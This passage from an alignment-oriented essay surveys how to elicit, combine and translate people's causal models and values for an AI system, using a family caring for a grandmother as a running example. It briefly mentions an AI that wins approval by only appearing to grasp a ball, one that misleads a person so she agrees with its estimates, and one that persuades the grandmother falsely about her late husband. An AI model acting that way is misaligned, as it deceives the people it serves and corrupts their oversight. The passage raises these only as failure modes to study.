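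Watching people can still be useful despite this result, but the observer has to supply assumptions that the behaviour can't confirm, such as that the daughter wants her mother to be well and usually remembers what she has learned. Most people would grant both, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about who is being irrational, which suggests that they share such assumptions. But a modeller who infers the daughter's beliefs about windows from her behaviour is still partly reporting these assumptions.

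### Choosing between interventions

Decision theorists have worked out which choices would reveal a causal model. Schenone's *Causality* (2018) gives conditions on a person's preferences that hold exactly when a single causal graph represents those preferences. Halpern and Piermont's *Subjective Causality* (2024) recovers a full SCM, with probabilities and utilities, from preferences between interventions, and characterizes when only one SCM fits. Ellis and Thysen's *Subjective Causality in Choice* (2021) uses how often someone picks each action after seeing data. Its representation excludes graphs in which two unconnected variables cause a third. This rules out the family's graph, because infection and medicine both affect Grandmother's health and neither affects the other.

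The review *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) concludes that this work is not yet ready for use on real people. Some of the methods require an impractically large number of choices, and Ellis and Thysen's assumes that people make no mistakes in fitting their models to data. All of them assume that people maximize expected utility, but people's choices generally violate that assumption. The review also describes Ambuehl and Huang's 2025 test of whether people's stated beliefs fit a causal graph at all. Graphs explained some of the variation in beliefs but left a substantial part unexplained.

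Two other recent papers have more limited aims. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (Kolb, Garg et al., 2026) has a robot estimate what a human teammate believes about the current state of a household, a much narrower task than inferring her causal beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that an agent acts on a world model and derives bounds on how well anyone could predict its behaviour in new surroundings from its past behaviour. In the daughter's case, the question would be whether watching how she uses the window all winter shows what she will do in a heatwave.

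### Language models that write the model

Language models can do some of the interviewing and drafting. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues had a language model interview 1,052 Americans for two hours each, and a model then used each transcript to answer survey questions as that person would. Its answers matched the participants' on 69% of the questions from a large social survey. When participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their own answers 81% of the time, so the model reproduced their answers about 85% as well as they did. This method doesn't produce a causal graph, though, and a model can predict someone's opinions without representing why she holds them.

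Nafar and colleagues (2025) asked language models for the probabilities in 80 published Bayesian networks, and the answers were better than random or uniform numbers. Those baselines are easy to beat, and the test measures knowledge of medicine or finance, not of any one person's beliefs. Wong and colleagues' system came closer to modeling a person's beliefs, but they compared it only with judgments pooled across people.

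*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) uses a language model to write short programs that could have produced a person's observed actions, then keeps the programs that fit. In a game with ten construction tasks, this method predicted people's next actions as accurately as human observers did. But such a program may be only a policy that contains no causal beliefs.

None of these figures shows that a language model can recover one person's causal graph. A draft graph could also make an interview worse. If the modeller shows the daughter a sensible-looking diagram with an arrow from sleep to infection, she may well accept the arrow even though she had never thought of that link before.

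### Knowledge somebody has already written down

Some researchers avoid interviews by using published classifications. *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang et al., 2025) compares AI models with graphs such as WordNet, a large database of English words, and ICD-9, an international classification of diseases. The method sums a model's probabilities for specific concepts to get the probability of the general concept that includes them. Suppose an image classifier gives 0.4 to oak, 0.3 to maple, 0.2 to pine and 0.1 to elephant. The total for "tree" is 0.9, so moving up one level removes about 75% of the classifier's uncertainty, measured as entropy. A classifier that split its probability among oak, bus and elephant would remain almost as uncertain at the higher level.

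The tested classifier was right on 67.7% of its test images. Moving up the human graph to "people" resolved 74% of its uncertainty about images of babies, boys, girls, men and women. Overall, though, only 18% of its mistakes came in cases where its predictions had settled on a single general concept. Some of the mismatches showed problems with the human graph. It separated sharks from whales for biological reasons that are hard to see in a tiny picture, and it had two arbitrary groups of vehicles because every group had to have five members. Four medical coding experts who used the method on hospital records found that people hadn't always applied the disease codes in line with the official classification.

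Such graphs are public, easy to obtain and open to correction, but their arrows mean "is a type of" or "is part of", not "causes". ICD-9 classifies sinusitis as a respiratory infection, but it can't be used to predict what would happen if Grandmother took her medicine. Despite the similar name, abstraction alignment therefore doesn't test for an abstraction map, which requires interventions at the two levels to agree. These databases also don't contain a family's idea of what it means for Grandmother to be herself. Boggust and colleagues acknowledge that a shared classification may not match any individual's concepts.

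### Do elicited models predict what people do?

In *Inference in the Wild*, McAnally, Davey and colleagues ran one of the more demanding tests. They interviewed two Australian fighter pilots about how to tell whether an unknown aircraft is friendly, neutral or hostile, and built a causal network from the answers. Nineteen pilots then made 2,960 judgments about aircraft in a simple simulation, asking for one piece of information at a time. Their agreement with the network was moderate, at 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

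Keeping the interviewees' arrows but estimating the probabilities from the pilots' judgments reduced the average mismatch from 0.59 to 0.20. A much simpler model did better, with a mismatch of 0.14 and an agreement of 0.86. It used only three cues (the aircraft's reply to an electronic identification signal, its origin and its posture) and allowed for pilots starting with different expectations. The comparison gives an advantage to the models fitted to the pilots' judgments, although McAnally and colleagues tested the mismatches on data held back from the fitting.

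The interviewees may have described a fuller model than pilots can use at speed. Interviewees have time and paper, while a pilot in the simulation has to keep the evidence in mind. McAnally and colleagues add that the three-cue model might describe sorting by resemblance, so they can't conclude that the pilots reasoned causally about identity. They think causal models may still guide predictions and plans, but they didn't test this. The study also doesn't show how well a pilot's own model predicts that pilot's judgments. In one scenario, two pilots had the same evidence, but one ended up 81% sure that the aircraft was hostile and the other 83% sure that it was friendly.

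### The same map twice

A map that changes between Monday and Friday can't be a record of stable beliefs. If people repeated each arrow 81% of the time, as Park and colleagues' participants did with their survey answers, and the changes were independent, a ten-arrow map would come out identical only 12% of the time (0.81¹⁰). Arrows may be more or less stable than opinions, so this is a rough estimate.

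Comparing drawings can also exaggerate the change. Pfautz and colleagues found that experts could represent identical reasoning with different variables. The daughter might draw "appetite" on Monday and "energy" on Friday and still give the same answer about the medicine. It is fairer to ask her questions about interventions and compare her answers with those derived from each map. Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove that she held the beliefs before the first interview, because she may remember what she said.

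The interview may well create part of the model, because people often make up explanations when asked for them. The methods for building networks encourage this. Nicholson and colleagues revised their network until the experts were satisfied, and McAnally and colleagues adjusted some of their network's probabilities until its conclusions matched the pilots' expectations. Both steps catch mistakes, but they also give experts repeated chances to settle on a view. By the end, the experts may believe the network because they have spent days working with it.

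A modeller could check for this by having the daughter make similar sets of decisions about her mother's care before and after the interview, while her brother makes both sets without an interview. If her map predicts her later decisions much better than her earlier ones, and her brother's decisions haven't changed in the same way, the interview probably gave her some of the beliefs in the map.

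## Combining several people's causal models

The daughter, her brother and the nurse would probably give an interviewer three different models of Grandmother. *Eliciting latent knowledge* avoids this problem by assuming that all humans share one Bayesian network. An AI system that worked for a real family would have to combine its members' models or keep several. To combine them, the family would have to settle the variables, the arrows and the probabilities, and people who agree on one can still disagree on the others.

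### Voting on the arrows

Suppose everyone accepts the same three variables: pain (A), poor sleep (B) and low spirits (C). The daughter thinks that pain ruins her mother's sleep and that poor sleep lowers her spirits. Her brother and the nurse each accept a different pair of arrows.

| | A→B | B→C | C→A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daughter | yes | yes | no |
| Brother | no | yes | yes |
| Nurse | yes | no | yes |
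| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

None of the three people's own graphs contains a loop, but two of the three support each arrow, so a majority vote produces a graph with a loop, which a standard SCM can't represent. Pain, sleep and mood may well affect one another over several days, and an SCM could represent this with separate variables for each day, but none of the three people believes that all these effects exist.

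Bradley, Dietrich and List (2014), in *Aggregating Causal Judgments*, show that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. They set four conditions for a rule that turns individual graphs into one:

- Universal domain: the rule accepts any combination of graphs without loops.
- Acyclicity: the combined graph never has a loop.
- Unbiasedness: whether the combined graph has a given arrow depends only on who accepts that arrow, and the rule treats yes and no alike.
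- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose graph always wins.

With three or more variables, no rule meets all four. Bradley and colleagues derive this from an earlier theorem about yes-or-no judgments on logically connected statements, but the idea fits in four steps:

1. Call a group decisive if the combined graph has an arrow whenever exactly the members of that group accept it. The first three conditions make the same groups decisive for every arrow. They also imply that either a group or everyone outside it is decisive, but never both.
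2. Any three decisive groups share a member. Otherwise the first could accept A→B, the second B→C and the third C→A. Nobody would accept all three arrows, yet the combined graph would have a loop.
3. The overlap of two decisive groups is therefore decisive. If it weren't, everyone outside the overlap would be, and those three groups would share no member.
4. Taking overlaps repeatedly leads to a smallest decisive group. If it had two or more members, either one of them alone or everyone except that person would be decisive, which would give a smaller group still. So it has one member, who is a dictator.

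Under majority voting among three people, every pair is decisive, and the three pairs have no member in common.

The family can avoid this problem by giving up one of the conditions. If they agree on the order in which things happen and accept only arrows from earlier to later, the combined graph cannot contain a loop, whatever the voting threshold. Bradley and colleagues find such agreement plausible in some situations. It is less plausible for pain, sleep and spirits, which all go on at the same time. Majority voting also works if people can line up in a single order so that, for each arrow, all the supporters stand on one side of all the opponents. The majority's graph is then the same as the graph of the person in the middle.

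A higher threshold no longer treats yes and no votes equally. With m variables and n people, it rules out loops only if an arrow needs more than n(m − 1)/m votes. Ten people with five variables would need nine votes per arrow. The three people in the table would need unanimity, which would leave them with no arrows. *Stable Causal Discovery via Directed Acyclic Graph Aggregation* (2026) gives the same fraction for combining graphs that algorithms have estimated from data, and adds that a lower threshold is enough when long loops are impossible.

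Even a simple majority vote can drop a belief that everyone holds. Say all three think the medicine cheers Grandmother up, the daughter because it helps her sleep, the brother because it restores her appetite and the nurse because it dulls her pain. Each arrow gets only one vote out of three, so the majority's graph leaves them all out and shows no effect of the medicine on her mood.

The family could also decide on each arrow in light of the others. If they vote on A→B, then B→C, and reject any arrow that would complete a loop, they end up with the daughter's graph. Starting from B→C gives the brother's, and starting from C→A gives the nurse's, so whoever sets the order determines the result. Another rule chooses the loop-free graph with the fewest total disagreements with the individual graphs. Here the three individual graphs tie, with four disagreements each. *Efficient Causal Structure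 Learning via Modular Subgraph Integration* (2026) merges estimated graphs by weighted voting and then deletes arrows until no loops remain, but every arrow in the family's loop has two votes, so there would be no reason to delete one over another.

Finally, the family could appoint the nurse as dictator for the arrows and still consult everyone about the probabilities.

### Pooling the probabilities

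If the family skipped the arrows and combined only probabilities, the simplest method would be linear pooling, a weighted average:

P(X) = w₁P₁(X) + … + wₙPₙ(X), with weights that add up to 1

When there are at least three events besides the certain and the impossible one, no other kind of rule satisfies two modest conditions: the group's probability for an event depends only on the individual probabilities for that event, and it is zero if they are all zero.

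But averaging can create a connection that nobody believes in. Suppose the anxious daughter gives probability 0.9 to her mother catching flu this winter (X) and 0.9 to the roof leaking (Y). Her calm brother gives each 0.1. Both consider the two events independent, so the daughter gives 0.81 to both happening and the brother 0.01. The average is 0.41. The averages for X and Y separately are 0.5, so independence would require 0.25. With equal weights, the excess is

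¼ × (P₁(X) − P₂(X)) × (P₁(Y) − P₂(Y)) = ¼ × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16

It vanishes only if the two people agree about at least one of the events.

On the pooled figures, learning that Grandmother has flu raises the probability of a leak from 0.5 to 0.82. An outsider who thought that either the daughter or the brother was right about everything could accept this, because a case of flu suggests that the daughter is right. But vaccinating Grandmother wouldn't prevent a leak, and a modeller who inferred causal arrows from the pooled distribution would wrongly connect flu and leaks. Christian Genest and Carl Wagner showed in 1984 that many pooling rules fail to preserve independence, and concluded that it was unreasonable to require them to. Bradley and colleagues want to keep the requirement where the independence rests on causal beliefs that everyone shares, which seems right for a causal model.

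Logarithmic pooling multiplies instead of adding. The pooled probability of each complete possibility is proportional to

P₁^w₁ × … × Pₙ^wₙ

*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* interprets this as averaging the experts' evidence. For flu and the roof, all four combinations come out at 0.25, so the two stay independent, but pooling doesn't always preserve independence. Suppose the daughter and her brother agree that Grandmother takes each of two drugs on half of all days, independently, so that she takes both on a quarter of them. They also agree on her chance of fainting, except when she takes both drugs, where the daughter says 0.9 and the brother 0.1. With equal weights, the pooled probability that she takes both drugs is then 0.17 instead of the 0.25 they agreed on, because they disagree about fainting.

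The choice of rule also depends on whether people formed their opinions from the same information. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) argue that linear pooling may be a fair procedure but isn't justified as a way of tracking evidence. They defend logarithmic pooling for people who share their information, and a related method that multiplies the probabilities without weights for people who don't. Suppose two doctors each start with a probability of 0.5 that Grandmother has an infection and raise it to 0.9 after a test. If they read the same blood test, the pooled probability should stay at 0.9. If they ran independent tests, their odds of 9 to 1 multiply to 81 to 1, a probability of about 0.99.

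Bradley and colleagues recommend settling the graph first, then pooling people's probabilities for each variable given its direct causes. In the flu and roof example, this gives each event a probability of 0.5 and both together a probability of 0.25. The nurse's opinion can also get more weight on drugs, and the daughter's more on moods. These weights could come from test questions, as in Cooke's method.

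It is hard to know what to ask people who reject the agreed graph. Suppose the graph has an arrow from poor sleep to low spirits, but the nurse thinks that pain causes both and neither affects the other. If she is asked how likely low spirits are after a bad night, she could give a high figure, because a bad night is a sign of pain. She could instead answer that keeping Grandmother awake would make no difference to her spirits. She could also answer as if she accepted the graph, but Bradley and colleagues see no clear way to derive that answer from her own model.

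Averaging people's estimates can also break an equation that each person's estimates satisfy. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) illustrates this with estimates of productivity, employment and their product. In the family's case, the daughter might predict two visits a week of three hours each, or six hours in all, and her brother four visits of one hour each, or four hours in all. Their average estimates are three visits, two hours per visit and five hours in all, but three visits of two hours add up to six hours.

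The family could leave the dispute open and record it as a credal set, an approach that *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) surveys alongside the others. This avoids some bad compromises, such as buying a bet on flu at the pooled price of 0.5 when the brother considers it worth 0.1. *Regret Averse Opinion Aggregation* (Elkin) objects to linear pooling because it allows groups to trade at prices their members regret.

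### Merging whole models

Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern (2020), in *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments*, start from complete models, with equations, and merge them only where they fit together. Suppose the daughter draws an arrow from the medicine straight to health, while the nurse draws one from the medicine to the level of the drug in the blood and another from there to health. The nurse's model contains at least as much information about health as the daughter's if three conditions hold:

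1. Among the variables in the daughter's model, her direct causes of health are also the nearest causes of health in the nurse's.
2. In the nurse's model, no outside input affects health by a route that avoids those causes.
3. If we set the other shared variables to the same values in both models, health comes out the same.

A looser version replaces the second and third conditions with a comparison of the models when unshared outside inputs are set to default values. Two models are fully compatible if their shared variables have the same possible values and this relation holds, in one direction or the other, for every shared variable that at least one model explains. The merged model takes each shared variable's equation from the more informative model and keeps every variable that appears in only one person's model. It never contains a loop, and each person's conclusions about their own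 variables still hold, given the defaults.

Merging can also reveal what neither person knew. Suppose the daughter knows that her mother drinks grapefruit juice every morning, and the nurse knows that the juice raises the level of this drug. The merged model links the mother's morning juice to a dangerous rise in her drug level, which neither model does alone.

When models conflict, Alrajeh and colleagues assign weights to the possible mergers. In their example, three experts advise a policymaker on famine. Expert 1 thinks political conflict causes famine only by reducing crop yields. Expert 2 thinks conflict causes famine directly. Expert 3 agrees with expert 2 and adds that government corruption causes conflict. The policymaker gives the experts probabilities 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 of being right and treats these as independent. Expert 1's model is incompatible with both of the others, which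 leaves four cases in which at least one expert is right.

| Who is right | Probability before rescaling | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Only expert 1 | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Only expert 2 | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Only expert 3 | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Experts 2 and 3 | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18 | 0.32 |

The chance that a policy will work is the total weight of the models in which it works. Suppose fighting corruption works only in expert 3's model, which is also the model we get by merging those of experts 2 and 3. Its chance of working is then 0.30/0.56, or 0.54. But the third row is odd, because everything in expert 2's model also holds in expert 3's, so expert 3 can hardly be right while expert 2 is wrong. Without that row, the chance would be 0.41.

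Full compatibility is a strict requirement. In one of Alrajeh and colleagues' examples, two experts on radicalization in prisons disagree about what leads to disorder. One names causes including corrupt and lax staff, and the other names overcrowding and deprivation. A partial merger can list all the causes, but nobody has said how disorder changes when both sets of causes change at once. The policymaker can also split the models into parts and merge the compatible ones. *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2020) extends merging to experts who draw different causal arrows because they focus on different things.

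Alrajeh and colleagues say that their method meets all of Bradley and colleagues' conditions except the equal treatment of yes and no. But they leave the merger of incompatible models undefined, so in practice their method also violates universal domain. This restriction is reasonable, because a merger of contradictory models would represent nobody's beliefs.

### Different variables

Alrajeh and colleagues also assume that experts who use the same variable name mean the same thing. If the brother uses "well" to mean free of infection and the daughter's meaning includes good spirits, merging their models by variable name would treat two concepts as one.

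Voting on concepts also faces an impossibility result. *Expert Classification Aggregation* (2024) shows that when a group must sort objects into categories and leave none empty, no rule can both respect unanimous verdicts and give two people the final say on one object each. Suppose the family must sort a cough and tiredness into "illness" and "ageing". The nurse, who decides about the cough, calls it ageing and the tiredness illness. The daughter, who decides about the tiredness, calls it ageing and the cough illness. If each has her way, both complaints count as ageing and the illness category is empty, although each woman put one complaint in it.

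Translating one person's variables into another's may work better than voting. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which one agent's latent variable must be a function of another's, if both agents make the same predictions about what they observe. Roughly, the first agent's variable has to be recoverable from any one of several separate pieces of evidence, and the second's has to account for all the dependence between those pieces. An infection might nearly meet the first condition, if a blood test and a doctor's examination are each almost enough to establish it. "Herself again" probably doesn't, because no single sign is enough. The result allows for small errors, but it assumes that the two people make the same predictions, which quarrelling relatives often don't.

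D'Acunto and Battiloro (2025), in *The Relativity of Causal Knowledge*, relate models without merging them. They regard the search for one true causal description as misguided and link two people through a coarser model that is an abstraction of both of theirs. In their toy example, one person's model is X → Z → Y, the other's is P → W → T → L, and the shared one is U → M. For the family, the daughter's might run from medicine through appetite to spirits, the nurse's from dose through drug level and bacteria to temperature, and the shared one from treatment to health. The daughter's knowledge reaches the nurse in two steps:

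1. An abstraction map turns the daughter's probabilities, with or without an intervention, into probabilities for treatment and health.
2. A second map turns those into probabilities for the nurse's variables that agree with them at the coarser level.

The nurse learns from the daughter how much the treatment helped but nothing about appetite, because the shared model leaves it out. If the brother hears from the daughter only through the nurse, he misses anything left out between the daughter and the nurse or between the nurse and him. He might have learned something different through a neighbour.

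A follow-up, *Networks of Causal Abstractions* (D'Acunto, 2025), gives conditions under which a whole network of such models can agree. *Learning Consistent Causal Abstraction Networks* (D'Acunto, Di Lorenzo and Barbarossa, 2026) presents a method for learning the maps from data, assuming Gaussian distributions and linear maps, and reports good results on synthetic data. This work does not yet show whether two relatives' models share an abstraction detailed enough to be useful.

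### Combining only the decisions

The family could instead let each person judge the options with their own model and then vote. They wouldn't have to agree on variables, and people who want the same option for different reasons could still choose it.

But majority preferences can form loops too. If the daughter ranks medicine above an operation above rest, her brother ranks an operation above rest above medicine, and Grandmother ranks rest above medicine above an operation, each option loses to another by two votes to one. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one* shows that conditions that lead to linear pooling for probabilities lead to dictatorship for yes-or-no judgments and for preferences.

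People can also vote the same way for different reasons, and pooling those reasons can favor the opposite choice. Suppose moving to the seaside will help Grandmother if either the air or the company does her good. The daughter thinks the air has a 0.9 chance of doing so and the company 0.1, and her brother thinks the reverse. If the two causes are independent, both people's estimates imply a 0.91 chance that the move will help. Averaging their probabilities for each cause separately gives 0.5 for the air and 0.5 for the company, which implies only a 0.75 chance. If the move is worthwhile only when its chance of helping is above 0.8, both will vote for it even though the pooled estimate is too low to justify it. Averaging their joint distributions instead keeps the 0.91 but makes the air and the company dependent.

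Voting on decisions also wastes complementary knowledge. The daughter and the nurse would both vote to continue the medicine, since neither knows enough to worry about the grapefruit juice. They might notice the risk if they talked, but no formula for combining their separate opinions captures that. Magnus (2013), in *What Scientists Know Is Not a Function of What Scientists Know*, argues that such formulas fail to capture the opinion of a scientific community, especially in the cases that matter. Similarly, if the daughter always asks the nurse about food and drugs, the family may know more than their models at any one moment would show.

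Suppose Grandmother believes that while the table her late husband built stays in the kitchen, he knows she hasn't forgotten him. Nobody else's model has a variable for what he knows, so her arrow would lose a vote on which arrows to include. Merging the models as Alrajeh and colleagues do would keep the arrow if her model were otherwise compatible with the others, but only with whatever weight the policymaker gives her. The shared abstractions that D'Acunto and Battiloro use would drop it, because nothing in her children's models corresponds to it. A vote on decisions could protect the table without anyone else representing her reason, provided that the others care how strongly she feels and somebody asks her before the table is removed.

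## The model people have and the model they would endorse

In Grandmother's model, her dead husband knows about the kitchen table, though he probably doesn't. An AI system that translates her values into its own world model could start from the model she has or from an improved one. Smaller changes raise the same choice. Making the daughter's probabilities coherent, or splitting "well" into several variables, replaces her model with one she might have had.

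### Interpreting people through their own mistakes

People's actions often make sense only given their false beliefs. In an example from *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior* (2025), a robot hand stops in front of a ball, and the person evaluating it approves because she thinks it has grasped the ball. If an AI assumes she approved of what actually happened, it learns that stopping in front of the ball is good. To learn that she wants the ball grasped, it has to interpret her approval in terms of what she mistakenly believed.

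The daughter's window is a similar case. Her choices fitted someone who values fresh air at 1 and overestimates the danger of draughts. She opened the window on 20% of days. If an AI assumed she knew that draughts were harmless, it would calculate the value she places on fresh air as ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.4, and conclude that she dislikes it.

But an AI that *planned* with her beliefs would keep the windows shut in a heatwave. An AI can avoid both errors by interpreting her choices with her model and predicting consequences with a better one. This works because both models include variables for windows and infections, and differ only in how one affects the other. It doesn't work for a variable that the better model lacks.

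Another reason to start from the actual model is that correcting it requires somebody to decide what counts as an error. A modeller who disapproves of operating on very old people could record the daughter's wish for a hip operation as a failure to understand the risks. A few such corrections would turn her model into his, though each might look like a minor improvement.

Still, nobody can use the actual model untouched, because the daughter's credences are incoherent and she may not have a single model to copy.

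### A spirit and a kitchen table

Wentworth's man who cares whether ghosts are happy seems easy to help, since ghosts that don't exist can't be unhappy. The alignment researcher Abram Demski makes the case harder in a follow-up with the same main title, *The Pointers Problem*. In it, a person and almost everyone she knows try to keep their ancestors' ghosts happy, and she explains honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives as ways to do so. An AI could still help her if it could infer how she would react to learning that there are no ghosts. Demski therefore adds that she doesn't trust her own reaction. She would eventually settle on new beliefs, but she can't tell now whether they would be any good, and she would want help thinking them through.

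People organize their lives around such beliefs. Harrison's *What if the Dead Are Never Really Dead?* describes traditional Chinese folk religion, in which gods, ancestors and ghosts all have roles and death begins a new relationship with the living.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Grandmother values her husband's contentment at 1 and his discontent at 0. If his spirit exists, keeping the table raises the chance that he is content from 0.2 to 0.9. The table also blocks her wheelchair, which she counts as a loss of 0.05. She gives his existence a probability of 0.95, so her expected gain from keeping the table is 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67, which is far more than the loss. An AI that gives his existence a probability of 0.001 calculates a gain of only 0.0007, which is less than the loss. If it combines her values with its own beliefs, it will throw the table out. The value it assigns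 to there being no spirit doesn't affect this choice, because that value is the same with or without the table.

The AI could instead persuade her that he is content wherever the table is, which would repeat the face powder example. It could do whatever would please him if he existed, which would save the table but might also spend her savings on him. Or it could try to work out what she would want if she stopped believing in him. Suppose she also lights a candle on the anniversary of his death and never tells even small lies, because he would know. Demski describes four ways a person might respond to losing such a belief, which might apply to her as follows.

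| Response | Table | Candle | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the values and drop the explanation | kept | kept | kept |
| Drop every value she explained through him | dropped | dropped | dropped |
| Keep what she would have come to value anyway | kept | dropped | kept |
| Take "he knows" to mean "we remember him" | kept | kept | needs another reason |

Her past behaviour can't show which response is hers, because she has always believed in him. Predicting her response wouldn't settle this either if she expects to be too upset to choose well.

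The modeller may also have misunderstood Grandmother. An essay on the *wisdom of ghosts* cites an argument by the philosopher D. Z. Phillips that treating "God is spirit" as a claim about a supernatural agent distorts the believer's language, and it raises the same question about ghosts. If the argument does apply to ghosts, the modeller was wrong to give her a yes-or-no variable for whether a spirit is content, and the fourth response is close to what she meant all along. But some people do mean it literally, so the modeller would have to ask her.

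### Who decides how to translate

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) makes an early formal proposal for an agent whose goal is no longer defined after it replaces its model of the world. A function φ maps the states of the new model to those of the old one, so that a new state s gets the utility U(φ(s)), where U is the original utility function. φ can also map a new state to a probability distribution over old states. A search picks φ and a function in the other direction so that each model predicts the other's state transitions and observations as closely as possible.

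He tries this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. In the best of ten runs, the search matched the new ends to the old ends, the new second cell to the old second and the new fourth to the old third, and split the new middle cell about equally between the old second and third. The right end therefore keeps its utility of 1, as one would hope. If the goal had been the third of the four cells, the same φ would send the agent to the fourth of the five and give the middle cell about half the utility.

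De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models. The method also returns its best match even when there is no good one, as with the spirit. Wentworth wants a general method that reports an error in such cases. He thinks errors would be fairly rare, provided he is right that different minds tend to arrive at the same abstractions. He concedes that there is no obviously correct way to handle them.

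Demski doubts that there is a general method for carrying a person's values over to an AI's world model. He also thinks nobody should impose one from outside, because people have their own preferences about how this is done. From a person's point of view, the best AI would use her beliefs as well as her utilities. If the AI thinks the moon is made of blue cheese and she doesn't trust that belief, she has no reason to want plans based on it. If she does trust the AI's model, an AI that uses her beliefs would use that model anyway.

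When Demski first suggested that an AI should use human beliefs, readers objected that those beliefs are too unreliable. He now means the prior (what someone believes before seeing the evidence) that people would *endorse on reflection*. People already revise their concepts when something they value turns out not to exist, and he wants an AI to learn which kinds of revision people approve of.

Demski illustrates this with depression. People talk about it as one hidden condition, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. An AI might represent each problem but have no variable for depression. Demski asks whether, in the *person's* model, the AI's estimates go up and down with the true value, so the AI doesn't have to find a translation. On the family's figures, for example, a tired face has a correlation of 0.36 with being unwell. If the daughter believes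 that an AI's blood test is right 95% of the time whether her mother is well or unwell, her own model gives the test a correlation of 0.76. She can then trust the AI's estimate more than her own without understanding how the test works. The AI's estimates have to be compared with her mother's health, because an AI rewarded for agreeing with the daughter's estimates could get her to agree by misleading her.

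Wentworth and Demski agree that the spirit needs more than a correspondence, but they differ over what to do when a good one exists. De Blanc requires φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, so the table Grandmother's husband built would match any copy that behaves the same way. Demski thinks she can reject that match.

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, treats the person as someone who is still learning what the world is like. Her construction works roughly as follows:

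1. Start with a loose model, which has a set of states, a starting state and a reward for each state. For each state and action, it gives a whole set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the person observes.
2. Add many detailed hypotheses, each with its own states and a map from them to the loose states.
3. Require each map to send the starting state to the starting state, and each hypothesis to keep its predictions, once translated, within what the loose model allows.
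4. Give each detailed state the reward of the loose state it maps to.
5. Give the hypotheses prior probabilities, and let the person learn from experience and act to get the highest expected reward.

Suppose Grandmother's loose model has two states, "content" and "discontented", for the spirit, and tending his grave leaves him content with a probability between 0.5 and 1. One hypothesis is that he notices the flowers, and another is that he hears the prayers. A grave with fresh flowers and no prayers maps to "content" under the first and "discontented" under the second. She can value his contentment without knowing which hypothesis is true. But she may never observe anything that lets her find out, and Kosoy acknowledges that it is unclear what such an agent can be sure of learning when two hypotheses predict the same observations.

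Kosoy agrees with Demski that the AI should adopt the person's prior along with her utilities. The AI could still do better than she does because it has other senses and other ways of acting, including using a computer, which lets it consider more hypotheses.

The construction handles draughts well, since a new hypothesis about infections doesn't alter the loose model. It is less helpful with the spirit. If the loose model, which never changes, has only the states "content" and "discontented", every hypothesis has to map to one of them, even the hypothesis that the dead are gone. The modeller could add a third state for "no spirit", but would have to give it a reward, and Grandmother doesn't trust herself to say what that should be.

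### Extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what people would want under better conditions. In its simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred would ask for box B if he knew this, so Yudkowsky says Fred wants box B in the sense that matters. The full proposal asks what humanity would wish if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and had grown up farther together. It counts only the wishes on which people largely agree.

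Yudkowsky uses three informal measures of how far to trust such a result. *Spread* is how unpredictable it is, *muddle* is how much it contradicts itself, and *distance* is how hard it would be to explain to the person as she is now. If nobody can predict which of the four responses Grandmother would choose, her case has a lot of spread, and he would keep the table to leave options open. He also wants distant results to count more as warnings than as instructions. If people's very distant future selves would prize cheesecake, that is a good reason not to destroy existing cheesecakes, but it doesn't justify filling everyone's life with cheesecake now. When spread and muddle are too great, the AI should stop rather than guess.

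He sees the danger of letting someone else do the extrapolating. He says a person helping a friend should go no further than the friend would readily agree to, and if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He doesn't hold a superhuman AI to the same rule, because carrying out a disastrous wish after a warning would not be kind. But a superhuman AI could change more than any human helper, and this exception gives Fred less protection from it.

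In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) questions whether idealization has a definite result. People could idealize Grandmother's attitudes by giving her all the relevant information, letting her vividly experience each outcome, removing her biases, or having representatives of her different outlooks negotiate. These procedures may give different results, and there may be no further fact that makes one of them correct. Yudkowsky's proposal would extrapolate people's attitudes according to their own wishes about how to do it. Carlsmith replies that a person's wishes may not determine a procedure. Even if they do, it is unclear why Grandmother's opinions about procedures should outrank her opinion about the table. He concludes that people can't always aim to match an idealized self and sometimes have to create themselves by choosing.

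This is a serious problem for the idea of a single model that a person would endorse, but it doesn't affect every correction equally. Almost any reasonable procedure would tell Fred to take box B. The philosopher David Enoch made a related point about watches in 2005. We charge a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch determined the time, any reading would be right and we would have no reason to improve it. Whether Grandmother has an infection doesn't depend on what her daughter thinks, so the daughter's belief can be more or less accurate. It is much less clear that there is an independent fact about what "well" ought to mean to her.

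### Values in the way people divide things up

Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that the way a person divides up situations and options is part of what she values, so choosing the variables involves her values too. Her main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha no longer thinks that separating meat from dairy matters, but when she plans lunch she still asks which of the two to have, and she still counts days from sunset. On this view, Masha is ambivalent, and she could become consistent either by dropping the old questions or by caring about the rules again.

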